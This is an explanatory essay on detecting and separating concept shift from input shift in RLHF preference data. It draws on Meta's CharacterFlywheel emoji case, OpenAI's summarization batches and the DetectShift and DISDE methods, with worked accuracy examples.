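This argument fails if the reward model can identify which batch a comparison came from. Suppose raters prefer the response with more emojis 75% of the time in October and 25% of the time in December. If the chat model wrote long replies in October and short ones in December, the reward model can learn to favor emojis in long replies and penalize them in short ones. It will then predict the raters' choice 75% of the time in both batches, even though their preference reversed. The mistake would show up only later, when a new chat model wrote long replies again and the reward model favored emojis in them, as raters did in October.

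Meta's reward models had plenty of clues about which batch a conversation came from. Their input included the character's instructions and the whole conversation so far, which could include replies from the chat model then in use. Meta released a new chat model between 12 and 34 days before the date of each batch. The version released on September 30 could also add an image to a conversation without being asked, which might have made October's chats easy to recognize.

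How Meta produced the second response in each pair could have left other clues. It either sampled the response from a pool of models or had a model rewrite one using prompts designed by experts. If raters mostly preferred the rewritten responses in one batch, a reward model could do well on that batch just by recognizing their style, but this would help little on a batch produced with different prompts. Meta discarded some pairs to prevent shortcuts based on length and emojis, but Nie and colleagues don't report accuracy by the source of the responses. Reliance on rewriting style might explain why old models fell so close to 50%, even if the raters didn't change.

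In another experiment, Meta trained two copies of the same chat model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. With real users, the first copy scored 10.6% higher on Meta's measure of how deeply people engage. This is evidence that the inputs had changed enough to matter, but it doesn't show that preferences stayed the same.

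### The change in the emoji guidelines

Nie and colleagues write that version 12 of the chat model used too many emojis, and that Meta adjusted the guidelines and the data mix for versions 13 to 15. Version 12 came out on November 25, 2024, and version 13 on January 5, 2025. They don't say when the guidelines changed, so the new ones may or may not have applied to the December 29 batch.

If the new rule did apply, the December model fitted all four batches despite some concept shift. The effect must have been small, though, because the November model judged 61.9% of December's static comparisons correctly, and neither of its predecessors did as well on the batch that followed its own. Removing pairs with very different numbers of emojis would also have left few comparisons for the new rule to decide.

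The size of the original problem is unclear. The text of *CharacterFlywheel* describes a sharp rise in emojis in versions 11 and 12, but its appendix reports them in 15.9% and 16.7% of responses, down from 20.2% in version 10. A rise in a chatbot's emoji use also doesn't prove that raters liked emojis. When Meta removed all emojis from the text its reward model scored, the policy still went from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per response during training. Nie and colleagues explain that the policy was imitating earlier turns in the conversations.

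### An older case: OpenAI's summarization batches

Uneven accuracy across batches also appears in OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries from 2020. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained reward models of three sizes on the training comparisons and measured their accuracy on 16 numbered validation batches:

| Reward model | Batch 11 | Batch 13 | Lowest batch | Highest batch |
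|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B parameters | 50.8% | 77.1% | 50.8% | 77.1% |
| 2.8B parameters | 60.3% | 70.8% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| 6.9B parameters | 65.3% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 77.1% |

Much of the smallest model's low accuracy on batch 11 came from the model's limitations rather than from a difference in the raters' tastes. The largest model was trained on the same data and was 14.5 points more accurate on the same labels. The gap between the best and worst batches also shrank from 26 points to 14 as the model grew.

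The remaining gap could have several causes. The validation comparisons covered 241 different pairs of policies, against 47 in the training data, so many of the summaries came from pairs not seen in training. Some comparisons were also harder than others. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that labelers agreed with the researchers between about 65% and 85% of the time, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the comparison. Its check for labeler drift found no clear change in the raters. Huang and colleagues note that there is little documentation of how the batches differed, which makes it hard to narrow down the cause.

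### What unlabeled comparisons can't show

Developers can look for shift without paying for labels by comparing the texts in two batches. Anything calculated from the texts alone, such as average length or the number of emojis, depends only on P(x). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that no monitor of unlabeled data can detect pure concept shift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors that use only unlabeled data rely on inputs and labels changing at the same time.

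That assumption is of little use for preference data, where the inputs change with nearly every batch. An alarm based on the texts would go off each time Meta released a chat model, whether or not the raters had changed, and it wouldn't be evidence of harm. More generally, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that detecting a shift in a deployed model's inputs doesn't reveal how the shift affects the model.

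### Relabeling old comparisons

To detect concept shift, a developer has to have current raters relabel old comparisons. Suppose a reward model's choices match 73% of the original labels on a set of old comparisons, 70% of current raters' labels on the same set, and 57% of their labels on new comparisons. The 3-point drop comes from changed labels, since the texts are the same, and the further 13-point drop comes from changed comparisons, since the same raters labeled both sets.

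Counting how many labels flipped would be misleading because, as in the kidney study, many flip even without concept shift. People also rate similar prompts inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that the typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar prompts they rated, though some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts.

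The accuracy of a fixed reward model is a better measure, because constant noise lowers it equally for old and new labels. The model must not have trained on the comparisons, or it may have learned the noise in the old labels. The sample also has to be large. With 1,000 relabeled comparisons, the margin of error on the difference could be as much as 4 points, so a 3-point drop could be chance.

Meta apparently did not run this test, but the data need not be difficult to collect. In the Reddit project, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool used to compare labelers. If a developer repeated some of these questions in the next batch, comparing the old and new answers would show whether labeling had changed. If the same people answered both times, the comparison would also show whether individuals had changed their minds, but this requires knowing who gave the old labels.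 According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, datasets often include timestamps but identify raters less reliably. If different people relabel the questions, differences in the answers may also come from a change in the mix of raters.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The split into 3 and 13 points depends on changing the labels first. Suppose emoji-heavy responses appear in 10% of old comparisons and 50% of new ones, and raters have turned against them. The reward model's accuracy might then be:

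| Labels | Plain comparisons | Emoji-heavy comparisons | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 73% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Current preferences | 73% | 41% | 70% | 57% |

In the relabeling test, the score falls from 73% to 70% when the labels change, then to 57% when the comparisons change too. This attributes 3 points of the drop to the labels and 13 to the comparisons. If the comparisons changed first, the score would fall from 73% to 72% and then to 57%, which would attribute 1 point to the comparisons and 15 to the labels. Both splits are correct. The order matters because neither change does much harm alone. Raters' new preference matters little while emojis are rare, and extra emojis do little harm while raters still like them.

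The second route needs the old raters' opinions of the new responses, which usually nobody can collect afterward. If the written instructions changed, however, raters can apply the old version to new comparisons. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing an order by using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. They estimate the missing combinations with importance weights. In the example, this method assigns 9 points to the labels and 7 to the comparisons.

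A developer can also break down the relabeling results by kind of comparison. The overall figure falls by 3 points, but on emoji-heavy comparisons it falls from 71% to 41%. Relabeling extra old comparisons of the kinds that have since become common would make such a change easier to find.

### The accuracy of a perfect model

Even a perfect reward model would lose some of the points that come from changed comparisons. A model with the exact preference probabilities would predict the more popular response each time, so it would be right 88% of the time on comparisons where raters split 88 to 12. If newer responses are closer and raters split 62 to 38, its accuracy would fall to 62%. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) demonstrates this in a simulation, where even predictors with full information about the new distribution gained or lost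 accuracy as the shift varied, because the task itself became easier or harder.

Rater agreement puts bounds on a perfect model's accuracy. Labelers in the Reddit project's training data agreed with each other 72% of the time. If all their comparisons were equally difficult, each labeler would pick the better summary 83% of the time, and a perfect model would be right 83% of the time. At the other extreme, labelers could be unanimous on 44% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, and a perfect model would be right only 72% of the time. The true limit is between 72% and 83%, provided the labelers judge independently and are interchangeable.

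Suppose a perfect model would score 80% on the old comparisons and 72% on the new ones. Then 8 points of the 13-point drop come from the new comparisons being harder, and retraining would not recover them.

A developer needs several labels per comparison to measure how often raters agree. Meta collected three for one subset. A reward model not trained on that subset matched a randomly chosen label 59.0% of the time, and matched the shared label 66.8% of the time on pairs where all three raters agreed. Further training raised the first figure by at most 1.2 percentage points and the second by about 4. Single labels can therefore be too noisy to show an improvement that is clear on unanimous pairs, although keeping only those pairs also makes the test easier.

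### Measuring the shift in each distribution

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer a statistical test for each kind of shift. Their method, DetectShift, measures the KL divergence between the old and new data, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The total divergence splits in two ways, just as the joint distribution does:

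KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) = KL(y) + KL(x|y)

The method estimates the total divergence by training a classifier to predict whether a labelled comparison comes from the old or the new data. The classifier's odds give the ratio of the comparison's probability in the new data to its probability in the old, and the average logarithm of this ratio over the new data gives the divergence. A second classifier, which uses only the texts, gives KL(x). Subtracting KL(x) from the total leaves KL(y|x), the measure of concept shift.

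Only the first split is informative for raw preference labels. The first response is preferred half the time in every batch, so KL(y) is zero and the second split assigns the whole change to KL(x|y), whatever its cause.

To test for concept shift, DetectShift fits a model of P(y|x) and uses it to generate many sets of artificial labels for the new comparisons. If the real labels give a larger divergence than nearly all the artificial ones, it reports concept shift. Its false alarm rate depends on how accurate the fitted model is. A Bradley-Terry model that can't represent a cycle of preferences might therefore cause a false alarm when only the responses have changed.

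DetectShift also requires some labels from the new data, and every kind of comparison in the new data must have had some chance of appearing in the old data. If an October chat contains an image the chatbot generated unprompted, and September's chatbot never did this, the ratio of probabilities is infinite and the divergence is undefined.

A large divergence doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy. In the emoji example, if we record only whether a comparison is emoji-heavy and whether the rater agreed with the reward model, KL(x) is 0.51 and KL(y|x) is 0.10. By this measure, the comparisons changed five times as much as the preferences, but the change in comparisons would have lowered accuracy by only 1 point if raters had still liked emojis.

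### Comparing only where the batches overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop in accuracy itself. Their method, DISDE, needs labels from both batches but doesn't require anyone to relabel old comparisons. It estimates the effect of changed labels from inputs that are common in both batches. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new probabilities of an input, the method gives it a weight in proportion to

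p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is small if either probability is small. A classifier that predicts which batch an input came from estimates these probabilities, and the inputs with the most weight are those it cannot easily assign to one batch. DISDE then moves from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old labels, switches to the new labels to measure concept shift, and finally moves to the new inputs.

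In the emoji example, DISDE attributes about 6 of the 16 points to changed labels, so the four approaches give four different answers:

| Approach | Points from changed labels | Points from changed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the old comparisons | 3 | 13 |
| Apply the old preferences to the new comparisons | 15 | 1 |
| Average the two orders | 9 | 7 |
| Use the shared comparisons (DISDE) | 6 | 10 |

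Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a model that predicted whether people had jobs. The model was trained on census data from West Virginia, and its accuracy dropped from 70% there to 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in P(y|x). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. Once they added it, a model trained only on West Virginia data reached 70% in Maryland. Unrecorded rater groups can create an apparent concept shift in the same way.

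They also used DISDE to examine a method that, like DIAL, is designed to make old and new inputs look alike inside the network. On satellite images, an ordinary classifier lost about 7 points on newer images, nearly all of it because the inputs had changed. The matching method reduced that part of the loss to less than 2 points, but the part due to a changed relation between the network's features and the labels rose from zero to 5.3, and the method did no better overall on the newer images. A developer who checked only whether the inputs looked alike would have missed the failure.

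DISDE needs less overlap than DetectShift because the batches have to share only some inputs. But it is invalid if they share none and unreliable if they share few. If a classifier could identify the date of nearly every chat in Meta's data from its style, DISDE would have almost nothing to compare. Describing each comparison more coarsely, for example by topic and length, would create more overlap, but a difference the description leaves out, such as the number of emojis, could then look like a change in preferences. Relabeling avoids this trade-off because the old and new labels are for the same texts.
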